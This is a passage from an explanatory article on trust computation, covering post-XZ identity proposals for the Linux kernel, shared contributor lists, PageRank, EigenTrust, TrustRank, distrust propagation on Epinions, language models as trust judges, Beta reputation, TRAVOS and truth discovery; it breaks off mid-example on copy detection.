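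In October 2024 Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, cited the XZ backdoor when he called for a way to prove that developers are real people with real relationships, without a central database of identities. The resulting design addresses two problems that LF Decentralized Trust sees in the kernel's web of trust. The web lacks privacy, because it works only if everyone can see who has signed whose key. It also requires manual work, which Ryabitsev does for the kernel but hundreds of other projects could hardly justify.

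The design replaces keys with decentralized identifiers, each of which points to a document listing its owner's current keys. A developer can therefore change keys without losing the relationships attached to the old ones. Two developers who know each other exchange identifiers that they use only with each other, and each signs a relationship credential for the other. Their software handles the exchange, and the relationship doesn't have to appear in any public graph.

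A community such as the kernel project can then issue membership credentials, which a developer could show to another project. If the community makes sure that each person gets only one, the credential also counts as proof that its holder is a real and unique person. The designers plan to use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let a developer prove this without revealing anything else.

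That last use raises the old question of whether trust is transitive. Membership of the kernel project is evidence that someone met its entry rule, and another project has to decide whether that rule suits its own purpose. The other project would also rely on the community that issued the credential, much as a browser relies on a certificate authority.

Proof of personhood may also be of limited help against the attacks that motivated the design. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026) mentions XZ and the "North Korean developer" problem, in which operatives get work under false identities. Those operatives are real people, so they could pass a test that checks only for personhood. A limit of one credential per person would do more to stop an attacker from running several accounts or returning under a new name after being exposed.

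The relationship credentials could supply the missing evidence, but only if people issue them with care. At a one-day event in February 2026, 200 attendees used an app to form more than 650 connections with one another and exchange credentials. LF Decentralized Trust presents this as a successful test, and it does show that the software is easy to use. It also shows how easy the credentials can be to get. If people give them to anyone they meet, a stranger could collect a respectable set in an afternoon.

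Kernel maintainers saw the tools at a workshop that same week. Applied Social Media Lab's *ASML presents at the Linux Foundation Summit Week* (2026) reports that the maintainers found the approach promising, though members of the lab helped design it. Affinidi, a company building the software, was more cautious and described the kernel version, Linux ID, as "still being explored". It said developers could import some existing keys.

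At a meeting in Prague on 7 October 2026, Reed and colleagues were due to demonstrate a working system that they called ready for kernel.org to adopt. Maintainers were due to review the kernel's own version at a second meeting there the next day. There is no sign that the maintainers agreed to switch. After the meetings, kernel.org's instructions still described the PGP keyring as the one in use and told developers to get a signature from someone in it.

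### Shared lists of contributors

Vouch, released in February 2026, is a simpler scheme with no chains of signatures. Each project lists the contributors it has vouched for and those it has denounced, and can import other projects' lists. A newcomer whom one project has accepted can then start work at another without proving themselves again.

A project that imports a list places referral trust in whoever maintains it. PGP keeps low ratings private, whereas Vouch also passes on denunciations, which could help a project block known troublemakers before they harm it. But one maintainer's grudge could also shut a contributor out of projects where nobody has dealt with them.

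Vouch would not have stopped the XZ attacker, who would have earned a place on the list legitimately and could then have used that place to approach every project that imported the list. A project could also count the same entry twice if two of its sources had copied it from a third. It is unclear how many projects import one another's lists, so it is hard to say yet whether shared denunciations do more good than harm.

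## How is trust computed from ratings and links?

PGP looks for chains of signatures from one user to one key. This becomes impractical for a program that rates every page on the web or every member of a large marketplace, because the number of possible chains grows very quickly and many loop back on themselves. From the late 1990s, researchers instead gave every member of a network a score that depends on the scores of whoever endorses it, and solved for all the scores together.

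### PageRank

The best-known example is PageRank, the method behind the original Google search engine. Brin and Page (2012), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual web search engine*, a reprint of their 1998 paper, treat a link from one page to another as a citation. A citation counts for more if the citing page has a high score, and for less if that page has many other links. In the form that most later papers use, the score of page p is

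r(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × [r(q₁)/n(q₁) + r(q₂)/n(q₂) + …]

Here N is the number of pages, n(q) is the number of links on page q, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the pages that link to p. The damping factor d is usually 0.85.

Brin and Page explain the formula with an imaginary surfer who clicks on links at random but occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. With d at 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time, and a page's score is the share of visits it receives. (They call d the probability of getting bored, but in their equation that probability is 1 − d.) The jumps stop the surfer from getting stuck among pages that link only to one another.

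*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), an early technical report on the method, describes PageRank as a measure of human interest and attention. A popular gossip site can attract plenty of both without being reliable. PageRank also doesn't distinguish between functional and referral trust. A page that many others cite passes on a high score, as if its popularity made it a good judge of other pages.

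### An example with three pages

Suppose page A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. All three start with a score of 1/3. The random jumps give each page 0.15/3 = 0.05 in every round. In the first round, C receives half of A's score and all of B's, so its new score is 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.167 + 0.333) = 0.475. B receives half of A's score, so its new score is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.167 = 0.192. A receives all of C's score and stays at 0.333. The next round repeats the calculation with the new scores.

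In the right half of the table, the bored surfer always jumps to A. A then receives 0.15 from these jumps in every round, while B and C get only what reaches them through links.

| Round | A, jumps anywhere | B | C | A, jumps to A only | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 | 0.150 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 | 0.511 | 0.064 | 0.425 |
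| 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 | 0.511 | 0.217 | 0.271 |
| Settled | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 | 0.452 | 0.192 | 0.356 |

C narrowly ranks first when the surfer can jump anywhere, but A leads clearly when all jumps go to A, which in effect makes A a trust root.

In the example, A and C endorse each other, which creates the kind of loop Jøsang warned about. About two thirds of A's score in the last row on the right is its own endorsement returning through C alone or through B and C. Damping keeps the returned endorsement from growing without limit, because each step passes on less than it received, but it doesn't remove the double counting.

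### EigenTrust

Brin and Page suggested sending the jumps to a chosen page or group of pages to personalise the results. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) applies the same idea to file-sharing networks, where strangers download files from one another and some files are fake.

Each member, or peer, rates the others by subtracting bad downloads from good ones. Negative results become zero, and each peer then divides its ratings by their total so that they add up to one. If Alice has had eight good downloads and two bad ones from Bob, two good ones from Carol, and one good and five bad from Dave, the differences are 6, 2 and −4. Her ratings are then 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Dividing by the total prevents a dishonest peer from giving its friends arbitrarily high ratings, but it also hides whether two peers with equal ratings are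 both excellent or both mediocre. Setting negative results to zero makes Dave look the same as someone Alice has never dealt with.

EigenTrust then weighs each rating by the score of the peer who gave it:

t(j) = (1 − a) × [c(1,j) × t(1) + c(2,j) × t(2) + …] + a × p(j)

Here t(j) is the trust score of peer j, and c(i,j) is peer i's rating of j. The last term gives a fixed share, a, to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. The right half of the table shows this calculation when A is the only pre-trusted peer, a is 0.15, and each peer gives equal ratings to all the peers it endorses.

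Kamvar and colleagues use functional trust as evidence of referral trust, assuming that peers who supply genuine files are also likely to be honest about other peers. Their simulations include attackers who exploit this assumption by supplying genuine files and then recommending accomplices.

The calculation is fast. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, it settled in fewer than ten rounds. In simulations where the attackers acted independently, fake files made up about 10% of downloads. Some of these were unavoidable because even honest peers in the model supplied a fake file 5% of the time.

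Another simulation had 20 peers, all honest. When everyone downloaded from the highest-scoring peer available, one peer kept gaining trust until it was on course to supply almost every download it could. A different peer took the lead in each run, so the lead probably came more from early luck than from quality. Kamvar and colleagues therefore let users choose peers at random in proportion to their scores, with a 10% chance of picking a peer whose score was zero. The same peer then handled only 8% of requests, and newcomers could earn a reputation.

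### TrustRank

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, use hand-checked websites as trust roots, which they call seeds. Their method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to spam. Spammers often link to good sites, however, so only links from trusted pages are useful evidence that a page is good.

Trust weakens in two ways as it moves away from the seeds. Dampening multiplies it by a fixed factor at each step, so with a factor of 0.85, a seed's trust of 1 falls to 0.85 after one link and about 0.72 after two. Splitting divides a page's trust equally among its links, on the reasoning that people who link to hundreds of pages choose each one less carefully. If one seed has two links and another has three, a page that both link to receives 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 before dampening. TrustRank does both by running PageRank with all random jumps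 going to the seeds.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tried this on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. To find useful seeds, they ran PageRank with the links reversed, which favours sites from which a reader can reach much of the web by following links. They examined 1,250 candidates and kept 178, accepting only sites run by an identifiable body such as a university or company.

They then sorted all the sites into 20 groups by score and checked a sample of 748 sites by hand, 135 of which were spam. The top five TrustRank groups had almost no spam, whereas nearly 20% of the second-highest PageRank group was spam. These percentages are rough because each PageRank group had at most 50 sampled sites. One of the researchers also did all the checking himself, after learning from professionals how to recognise spam. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the seeds helped. The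 seeds could not help assess the 13 million sites with no incoming links, which all scored zero unless they were seeds themselves.

### Global and personal scores

EigenTrust starts with Alice asking her friends about Carol, then her friends' friends, and so on. Kamvar and colleagues show that if everyone keeps asking, they all end up with the same scores, wherever they started. The result is a global score, which describes Carol's standing in the whole network.

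The computation of a personal score has to keep returning to the user's own trust roots. In the three-page example, A ranks first if the root is A, but C ranks first if the root is B or C. Each page's PageRank score is the average of its three personal scores. PageRank therefore counts every page equally as a trust root, including any pages made by a spammer.

A global score needs only one calculation, while personal scores require one for each user. Kamvar and colleagues suggest a compromise in which each peer mixes the global score with its own experience. A peer can then avoid another that serves everybody else well but treats it badly. In the garage example, this would help Alice only after the garage had repaired her own car.

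Neither kind of score shows how much evidence it is based on. In *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014) criticize the whole family of methods for producing a number without a measure of confidence in it.

### The Epinions experiment

*Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) computes personal trust scores and tests them on data from Epinions, a website where people reviewed products and could mark other reviewers as trusted or distrusted. Epinions paid reviewers according to how many people read their reviews, which encouraged cheating. Partly for that reason, it introduced distrust ratings about six months after its launch. The data covered 131,829 users and 841,372 ratings, 85% of which expressed trust.

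Guha and colleagues considered four kinds of evidence that Alice would trust Carol. In the table, B is a matrix with a 1 wherever the person in the row trusts the person in the column, and Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped.

| Method | Evidence that Alice would trust Carol | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Direct propagation | Alice trusts Bob, and Bob trusts Carol | B |
| Co-citation | Alice and Dave both trust Bob, and Dave also trusts Carol | BᵀB |
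| Transpose trust | Alice trusts Bob, and Carol trusts Bob, who may return her trust | Bᵀ |
| Trust coupling | Alice trusts Bob, and Bob and Carol trust some of the same people | BBᵀ |

Multiplying B by one of these matrices carries trust one step further, and repeating the multiplication extends it more. The researchers tested direct propagation alone, co-citation alone, and a mixture of all four methods with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. They combined these with three treatments of distrust, three ways of weighing short chains against long ones, and three ways of turning a score into a yes or no, for a total of 81 schemes. To test each scheme, they hid 3,250 real ratings one at a time and used the scheme to predict the hidden rating.

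Always guessing "trust" would be wrong only for the 498 distrust ratings in that sample, an error rate of 15.3%. Guha and colleagues therefore also reported errors on a balanced set of those 498 distrust ratings and 498 trust ratings, where the same strategy is wrong half the time. The table compares this strategy with the best results for each kind of evidence.

| Prediction method | Error on all 3,250 ratings | Error on the balanced set |
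|---|---|---|
| Always predict trust | 15.3% | 50.0% |
| Direct propagation only | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Co-citation only | 6.6% | 15.9% |
| All four methods | 6.4% | 14.7% |

The mixture did best, but its lead over direct propagation was about ten ratings out of 3,250. Choosing the best of 81 schemes by their results on the same ratings also favours schemes that did well by chance.

The last step, turning a score into a yes or no, made a much bigger difference. The best method ranked everyone Alice had already rated by calculated score, found Carol's place in the ranking and gave her the most common rating among the people ranked closest to her. For the winning mixture, this cut the error on the balanced set to 14.7%, from 25.3% with a cut-off based on the whole site's share of trust ratings. Much of the accuracy therefore came from Alice's own earlier ratings.

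Guha and colleagues had expected direct propagation to work best and were surprised that co-citation did so well. Co-citation can work even if trust isn't transitive and Alice has never heard of Dave. If Alice and Dave agree about Bob, they may have similar tastes, so Dave's view of Carol is a clue to what Alice would think of her. Similar tastes may also partly explain why direct propagation works, since people probably tend to trust reviewers who like the same things they do.

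### Distrust

Distrust is harder to pass on than trust. If Alice distrusts Bob and Bob distrusts Carol, Alice might trust Carol as the enemy of her enemy, or she might decide that Carol must be worse than Bob if even he distrusts her. Multiplying ratings of +1 and −1 gives the first answer, because two negatives make a positive. It can also produce absurd results. If Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol and Carol distrusts Alice, the product around the loop is −1, so Alice ends up distrusting herself.

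One-step distrust avoids the choice because Alice ignores all the opinions of anyone she distrusts. Trust can still travel along several links, and the people she comes to trust this way can warn her about others. Among the schemes that used only the scores from the final round, this worked best in all nine comparisons. Results were mixed for the schemes that added up scores from shorter and longer chains, and with direct propagation some of them did better without distrust. Letting distrust travel as far as trust was the riskiest option, with error rates as high as 36.8%, more than twice that of always predicting trust.

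The experiment provides little evidence about long chains, because most of the hidden pairs were only two steps apart. It also tested only pairs in which one user had chosen to rate the other. The results therefore don't fully support Guha and colleagues' claim that their system can predict trust between any two people.

### Judging news sites by their links

The Epinions ratings show whom people trusted, but not whether that trust was justified. Trust scores for news sites can be tested more strictly, against journalists' ratings of their reliability. In *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024) used 103 million articles to map 909,354 connections between 17,057 English-language news sites. They gave known reliable sites a value of +1 and known unreliable ones −1, then compared four ways of spreading these values through the network.

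One method passes values forward along links, much as TrustRank does, but includes negative seeds. Another scores a site by what it links to. If 60% of a site's links go to a known reliable site and 40% to a known unreliable one, its first score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A combined method raises a site's score when reliable sites link to it and lowers it when the site links to unreliable ones. The direction of the link matters because any site can link to the *New York Times*, but few can get the *New York Times* to link to them. In the last method, each site "invests" its reliability in the sites it links to and collects a share of the returns.

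The estimated scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with journalists' scores, where 1 means an identical order. The method scored 81 out of 100 on macro F1 when labelling sites as reliable or unreliable. This measure gives both labels equal weight and penalises missed cases and false alarms.

These are good results for a method that doesn't read the articles. But it starts from sites that people have already rated, so it extends human judgements and can't replace them. It works because similar sites tend to link to one another, as the maps in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024) also show. However, sites can be similar in ways other than reliability, such as politics. *Mapping the Media Landscape* (2024) applies the same approach to political bias, on the hypothesis that sites share both their bias and their factual standards with their neighbours.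 If so, an accurate site could get a low score because its political allies are unreliable. A fact-checker who links to false stories to refute them faces a similar risk.

Another problem is that bad examples are scarce. *CrediBench* (2025), a larger dataset for the same kind of research, has relatively few illegitimate sites, largely because such sites often get taken down.

### Language models as judges of trust

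*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) describes a shift over the past decade from fixed formulas to machine learning. Graph neural networks, for example, learn how trust spreads through a network from rated pairs of users, but they usually need thousands of examples. *LLM4Trust* tests whether language models can learn this from three examples.

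The researchers began with small artificial networks, usually of five members. They asked eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about five properties of trust. With the best prompts, accuracy was at least 97% on every property. But for two of the properties the correct answer was always zero, so a model that always answered zero would have scored 100% on those two.

For questions about trust chains, the researchers defined the correct answer as the lowest trust level along the chain, the same rule Sequoia uses for PGP keys. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave that answer only 5% of the time without help, but 100% of the time when the prompt included expert knowledge about trust. Random guessing would have scored 20%, so without help the model was probably applying some other rule, perhaps one that lowers trust at every step. That wouldn't be a mistake, since the lowest-level rule is only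 one of several conventions. The test therefore shows that the model can follow a rule, but not that it knows how trust ought to spread.

The researchers then tested three of the models on real networks, using 1,000 pairs from each network and repeating the test five times. The networks included PGP, a version of Epinions, and Advogato, where programmers rate one another's skills. Since most networks were too large for a prompt, each prompt included only a small part of the graph around the pair, with at most 60 ratings for Advogato, 10 for Epinions and 5 for PGP. The scores below amount to the share of correct answers.

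| Method | Advogato | PGP | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoleTrust, an older formula | 0.584 | 0.640 | 0.691 |
| Best graph neural network with three examples | 0.518 | 0.714 | 0.783 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with three examples | 0.669 | 0.850 | 0.881 |
| TrustGNN, trained on 80% of the ratings | 0.744 | 0.872 | 0.881 |

On Epinions, DeepSeek-V3 matched a graph neural network that had learned from 569,206 ratings. The comparison slightly favors DeepSeek-V3, because its prompt also contained the ratings in the surrounding part of the graph. DeepSeek-V3's error rate on balanced data was 11.9%, compared with 14.7% for Guha and colleagues, but the two studies used different versions of the Epinions data.

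Two Bitcoin trading networks, where at least 90% of ratings express trust, were harder. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.678 and 0.609 on a measure that gives trust and distrust equal weight. TrustGuard, a fully trained program designed for ratings that change over time, had similar scores of 0.682 and 0.590. The other two language models did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both networks.

The language models were also easy to mislead. Reversing 30% of the ratings in the prompt lowered DeepSeek-V3's score on the smaller Bitcoin network by about 11 points. The score fell by 22 points when the false ratings also carried recent dates, and by 36 when the three worked examples were wrong. A defence that filters suspicious ratings and corrects inconsistencies recovered part of the loss.

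Language models can explain their answers. In a study with 20 volunteers, the explanations raised people's accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But a language model needs several seconds to judge each pair, while a trained network can judge thousands in under a second. The researchers therefore suggest starting with language models on new platforms, where ratings are scarce, and switching to a trained network later. The smaller Bitcoin network, for example, collected only 54 ratings in its first month.

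## How can a source's reliability be learned from its record?

A PageRank score shows where a source stands, but not how much evidence lies behind the score. A count of good and bad outcomes keeps both pieces of information. Suppose Carol has repaired Alice's car several times, with p good repairs and n bad ones. If every repair has the same unknown chance x of going well, and Alice starts out thinking all values of x from 0 to 1 equally likely, her beliefs about x follow a Beta distribution. This is a curve whose height at x is proportional to

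xᵖ × (1 − x)ⁿ

The curve starts flat. Each good repair shifts it towards 1, each bad one shifts it towards 0, and it generally narrows as the record grows. Its mean is the probability that the next repair will go well:

(p + 1)/(p + n + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 come from the flat start, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary good repair and one imaginary bad one to the record. Statisticians call this formula Laplace's rule of succession.

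A garage with 8 good repairs out of 8 and a garage with 80 out of 80 both have a success rate of 100%, but the formula gives 9/10 = 0.90 for the first and 81/82 = 0.99 for the second. The curves differ even more than the means. The chance that the garage's true reliability is below 0.9 is 39% after 8 good repairs, but only 0.02% after 80.

Two sources with the same mean can deserve different confidence. Wang and Singh's *Evidence-Based Trust* compares a record of 6 good outcomes and 2 bad ones with a record of 69 good and 29 bad. Both have a mean of 0.70, but the second curve is about a third as wide. The paper measures certainty by how far the curve departs from a flat line, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four good outcomes out of four give a certainty of 0.54, while two good and two bad give only 0.29. Because mixed outcomes lower certainty, more evidence can reduce it, for example when good outcomes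 begin to arrive after a run of bad ones.

Wang and Singh used their measure to predict the next rating each of five Amazon sellers would receive. For all five, its error was smaller than the error from using the seller's average rating as the prediction (0.388 against 0.473 for the first seller). But the sample was small, all five sellers sold the same film soundtrack, and buyers' ratings on such sites are mostly high.

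### The Beta reputation system

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) turned these counts into a rating method for online markets. A seller with seven good ratings and one bad one scores (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.8. A buyer who is only half satisfied can add 0.5 to both the good and bad counts. The market combines ratings from several buyers by adding their counts, which is valid only if the ratings are independent. A forgetting factor can reduce the weight of old ratings.

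The market can also give more weight to ratings from expensive sales. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, until the buyer grew suspicious. Two of the men had earned good ratings by praising one another and making some honest sales. Weighting by price would make it harder to build a reputation cheaply before a large fraud, although accomplices could still report expensive sales that never took place.

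Ratings from a reputable member count for more. Suppose Bob has R good outcomes and S bad ones on his own record, and reports r good and s bad outcomes for Carol. The system multiplies both of his reported counts by

2R / [(S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R]

If Bob has a record of 8 good outcomes and 0 bad ones, and he reports 7 good and 1 bad for Carol, the multiplier is 16/36. His report then counts as about 3.1 good and 0.4 bad, and Carol's score is 0.74 instead of 0.8. A report from someone with no record has no effect on her score.

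The formula also limits what Bob can gain by exaggerating. However many dealings with Carol he claims, his report counts for at most 2R/(S + 2) outcomes, which is eight here. But the limit rises as his own record improves, so a liar who has built up a good record can still do damage.

The bigger weakness is in how Bob earned his record. In the market that Jøsang and Ismail describe, members rate one another after each transaction, and a member's resulting reputation also determines how much their own ratings count. Like EigenTrust, this treats functional trust as referral trust, even though an honest trader may want to harm a competitor with an unfair rating.

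### Judging advisers by their advice

In *TRAVOS*, a method for software agents that buy services from one another, Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) judge advisers by how accurate their earlier advice turned out to be. An agent first estimates a seller's reliability from its own experience and calculates how likely that estimate is to be within a chosen margin of the truth. It asks other agents only if that likelihood is too low.

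Suppose Bob reports 14 good dealings with Carol and 6 bad ones, which gives a mean of 0.68. TRAVOS divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal ranges, such as five ranges of 0.2, which puts Bob's report between 0.6 and 0.8. Alice looks up all her past dealings with anyone about whom Bob had first given her an opinion in that range. If 7 of those dealings went well and 3 badly, she draws the Beta curve for 7 and 3. The share of the area under the curve between 0.6 and 0.8 is her estimate of Bob's accuracy, here 0.54. With 70 good dealings and 30 bad ones, it would be about 0.97, because she could be much surer that his advice matched the results.

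She then moves Bob's report towards the flat curve, which represents no information. With an accuracy of 0.54, the report's mean and spread move 46% of the way there. Converted back into counts, Bob's 20 dealings shrink to about 2.6 good ones and 1.4 bad ones. The method deliberately shrinks very large counts the most. Teacy and colleagues show that an adviser who claims about 10,000 evenly split dealings can lower a well-supported estimate from 0.66 to 0.51 if nobody discounts the claim.

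This method partly solves the problem of the garage that treats Bob better than Alice. If many businesses favour Bob, his honest praise will repeatedly differ from her experience, and TRAVOS will give it less weight without Alice having to find out whether he is lying or just gets better treatment. But if only Carol favours him, his good record on other businesses will make his advice about Carol look more reliable than it is.

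Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 sellers, whose reliability ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and 20 advisers. Some advisers were accurate, some added random errors, and some lied by turning good reports into bad ones and bad ones into good. They compared TRAVOS with a later version of the Beta reputation system that ignores opinions far from the average.

Whenever any advisers lied, TRAVOS did at least as well as the Beta system, and it improved as the buyer gained experience of the advisers. The Beta system did not, because it keeps no record of who gave bad advice. When half the advisers lied, both methods beat a buyer who assumed that every seller was 50% reliable. When all of them lied, both did worse than that buyer, though the lies affected TRAVOS less. The Beta system had a small advantage when every adviser made random errors and the buyer had dealt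 with each of them fewer than ten times. The errors averaged out to zero, so removing the outliers worked well.

Learning about advisers takes time. When half of them lied and the buyer had only 10 past dealings with each, combining their advice with direct experience was worse for a while than using direct experience alone. With 20 past dealings, the problem disappeared.

The simulated liars lied every time, which makes their reliability easy to learn. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a source's behaviour stays the same. This assumption makes the method vulnerable to the XZ attacker's strategy of earning trust before abusing it.

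### When nobody sees the outcome

TRAVOS works only if Alice eventually learns whether the advice was good. Readers of a news report or a historical claim often never learn whether it was true, and have only the claim itself to go on. An unlikely claim is some evidence against its source. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two models in which a listener revises their belief in a claim and their trust in its source at the same time.

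The simpler model comes from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In it, a source is either fully reliable and always reports the truth, or its reports are unrelated to the truth, as if it tossed a coin. The listener doesn't know which kind it is.

Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.1 before anyone speaks. The source is reliable with probability 0.7, and otherwise asserts the claim at random half the time. In 1,000 such cases, the claim is true in 100 and false in 900, and the source asserts it in 220:

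| Cases in which the source asserts the claim | Claim true | Claim false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable source | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Random source | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 85 | 135 | 220 |

After the assertion, the probability of the claim is 85/220, or about 0.39, and the probability that the source is reliable is 70/220, or about 0.32, so the listener believes the claim more than before but trusts the source less. Whatever the source says next will therefore carry less weight. If it asserts something that the listener thinks has an even chance of being true, the probability rises only to 0.66, compared with 0.85 at the original level of trust.

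Trust in the first source can recover if other sources support its claim. If a second, independent source with the same starting reliability also asserts the unlikely claim, the claim's probability rises to 0.78 and trust in the first source recovers to 0.64. A third such source raises these to 0.95 and 0.78, so the first source ends up more trusted than at the start. Madsen describes this fall and recovery as U-shaped. An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supported Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their trust.

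The other model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, treats reliability as a scale. A source at 1 is always right, a source at 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and a source at 0 is always wrong. The listener's trust is a probability distribution over this scale, often a Beta distribution. If its mean is 2/3, an assertion doubles the odds the listener gives the claim, so a claim with a probability of 0.1 rises to 0.18, while the mean of the trust distribution falls to 0.55. If the mean falls below 0.5, the listener treats an assertion as evidence that the claim is false. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer whose praise for one car makes a customer prefer another.

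People seem to judge sources by what they say. Collins and colleagues asked volunteers to read short claims from different sources. In one example, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommended valium or plenty to drink for a bad cough. Unexpected claims lowered people's trust in the source, and trust in the source affected how convincing they found the claim. The sources were invented and the volunteers encountered them only briefly, so the experiments do not show how much one odd claim would damage trust in a familiar source.

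### Can a wrong belief protect itself?

One objection to this way of updating is that it rewards sources for agreeing with the listener, so someone who starts with a false belief will come to distrust the people who could correct it. In the example below, Alice thinks a first claim is unlikely and Dave thinks it likely. Both give Bob and Claire each a 0.7 probability of being reliable, and both think a second claim has an even chance of being true. Bob then asserts both claims and Claire denies both.

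| | Alice | Dave |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the first claim, before and after the reports | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Trust in Bob after the first claim | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Trust in Claire after the first claim | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Belief in the second claim after both reports | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Alice and Dave heard the same words, started with the same trust in each speaker and did not at first disagree about the second claim. They now disagree sharply about it, although both applied Bovens and Hartmann's model correctly. Collins and colleagues report that simulated societies built on Olsson and Angere's model typically split into opposing camps in a similar way.

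One reply is that the arithmetic is sound and the fault is in the starting beliefs. If Alice has good grounds for giving the first claim a probability of 0.1, she is right to doubt Bob. But she can't tell from the reports alone whether she or Dave started with the right beliefs.

A better reply is that enough independent confirmation outweighs almost any starting belief. With sources like those above, each new assertion multiplies the odds of a claim by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, so even a claim with a probability of 1 in 1,000 becomes more likely than not after four assertions. This works only if the sources are independent and mostly agree. When they contradict one another, as Bob and Claire do, their assertions cancel out and leave the starting belief unchanged.

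Shortcuts in the calculation make the problem worse. Suppose the source in the first example asserts the claim and later denies it. A fully reliable source could not do both, so its reliability should fall to zero and the claim should return to 0.1. But a listener who updates after each report, and then treats the new figures for the claim and the source as independent, ends with 0.25 for the claim and 0.36 for the source. If the denial comes first, the figures are 0.16 and 0.14. Storing every report and recalculating from scratch removes this dependence on order, but it takes more memory, and Alice and Dave would still disagree.

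Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2018), in *How Good is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?*, tested whether updating trust improves accuracy. Their simulated agents received ten reports from one source about one claim. Some agents used Olsson's model to revise their trust after each report, while others kept their trust fixed at about two thirds. Without useful background knowledge, both kinds of agent ended up with about equally accurate beliefs. Neither could recognise a habitual liar, because an agent that mildly trusts its source at the start takes a run of consistent lies to be true.

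Agents that updated their trust did noticeably better against liars when they knew how often claims of that kind were true, but even then they made large errors in many conditions. When sources were very reliable and claims were almost always true or almost always false, they did worse than agents with fixed trust, because they gave too little weight to surprising but correct reports. The notes to a published version of the simulation, Computational Model Library's *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, also conclude that the strategy beats a fixed guess only if background knowledge is accurate enough. It is therefore sensible to check outcomes whenever possible, and to adjust trust based on surprise alone only on subjects the listener already knows well.

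### Truth discovery

A listener who hears many sources on many questions can also estimate how reliable each source is, even if nobody has checked the answers. A site that agrees with the best-supported answers on a hundred questions deserves more weight on the next one. Methods that estimate the answers and the sources' reliability together are known as truth discovery. Song and Barber describe a similar method for consumer ratings, which calculates product scores and reviewers' weights at the same time and gives less weight to reviewers who often disagree with the rest.

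The largest early example was a Google research project, which Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues described in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). Programs read web pages and extracted simple facts, such as a person's nationality. The basic calculation works as follows:

1. Give every site the same starting accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. For each question, calculate the probability of each answer from the accuracy of the sites that give it.
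3. Set each site's accuracy to the average probability of its answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 2 depends on the number of possible wrong answers to a question, k. A site with accuracy A gives the right answer with probability A and any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − A)/k, so each site multiplies the weight of its answer by kA/(1 − A).

Suppose two sites with an accuracy of 0.6 give a politician's birthplace as Leeds, and one site with an accuracy of 0.95 gives it as York. With ten possible wrong answers, Leeds has a score of 15 × 15 = 225 and York has 190. The nine other towns have a score of 1 each, so the probabilities are about 0.53 for Leeds and 0.45 for York. If Leeds and York were the only options, Leeds would score 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and York would score 19, so York would be the clear favourite. Two mediocre sites are unlikely to pick the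 same wrong town out of ten by chance, so their agreement is much stronger evidence when there are more possible towns.

The Google researchers' programs often misread pages, so a false claim in the database could have come from the site or from a program's error. To tell these apart, the researchers also estimated how accurate each program was and how likely it was that a page stated the claim. If several accurate programs found the same claim on a page, the page probably did state it, and if the claim was false, the error could be attributed to the site.

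They applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. The estimates correlated only weakly with popularity. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness.

This is good evidence that links and factual accuracy measure different things. But the method can assess only sites that state enough simple facts, and a site can score well by getting trivial facts right. If most sites share an error, the method will also raise its accuracy estimates for the sites that repeat it and lower them for the few that are right, much as Alice came to distrust Bob. Starting from some answers that people have checked reduces this danger, as hand-picked seeds do in TrustRank.

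### Detecting copies

Agreement is strong evidence only if the sites reached their answers separately. If one of the two sites that say Leeds copied the other, Leeds should get 15 instead of 225, and the probability of York rises to 0.89. Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. Two careful sites often agree because both are right, but they seldom make the same mistake independently.

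For example, suppose two sites are each right 80% of the time on questions with ten possible wrong answers. The table compares what to expect if they work independently and if one copies 80% of its answers from the other.

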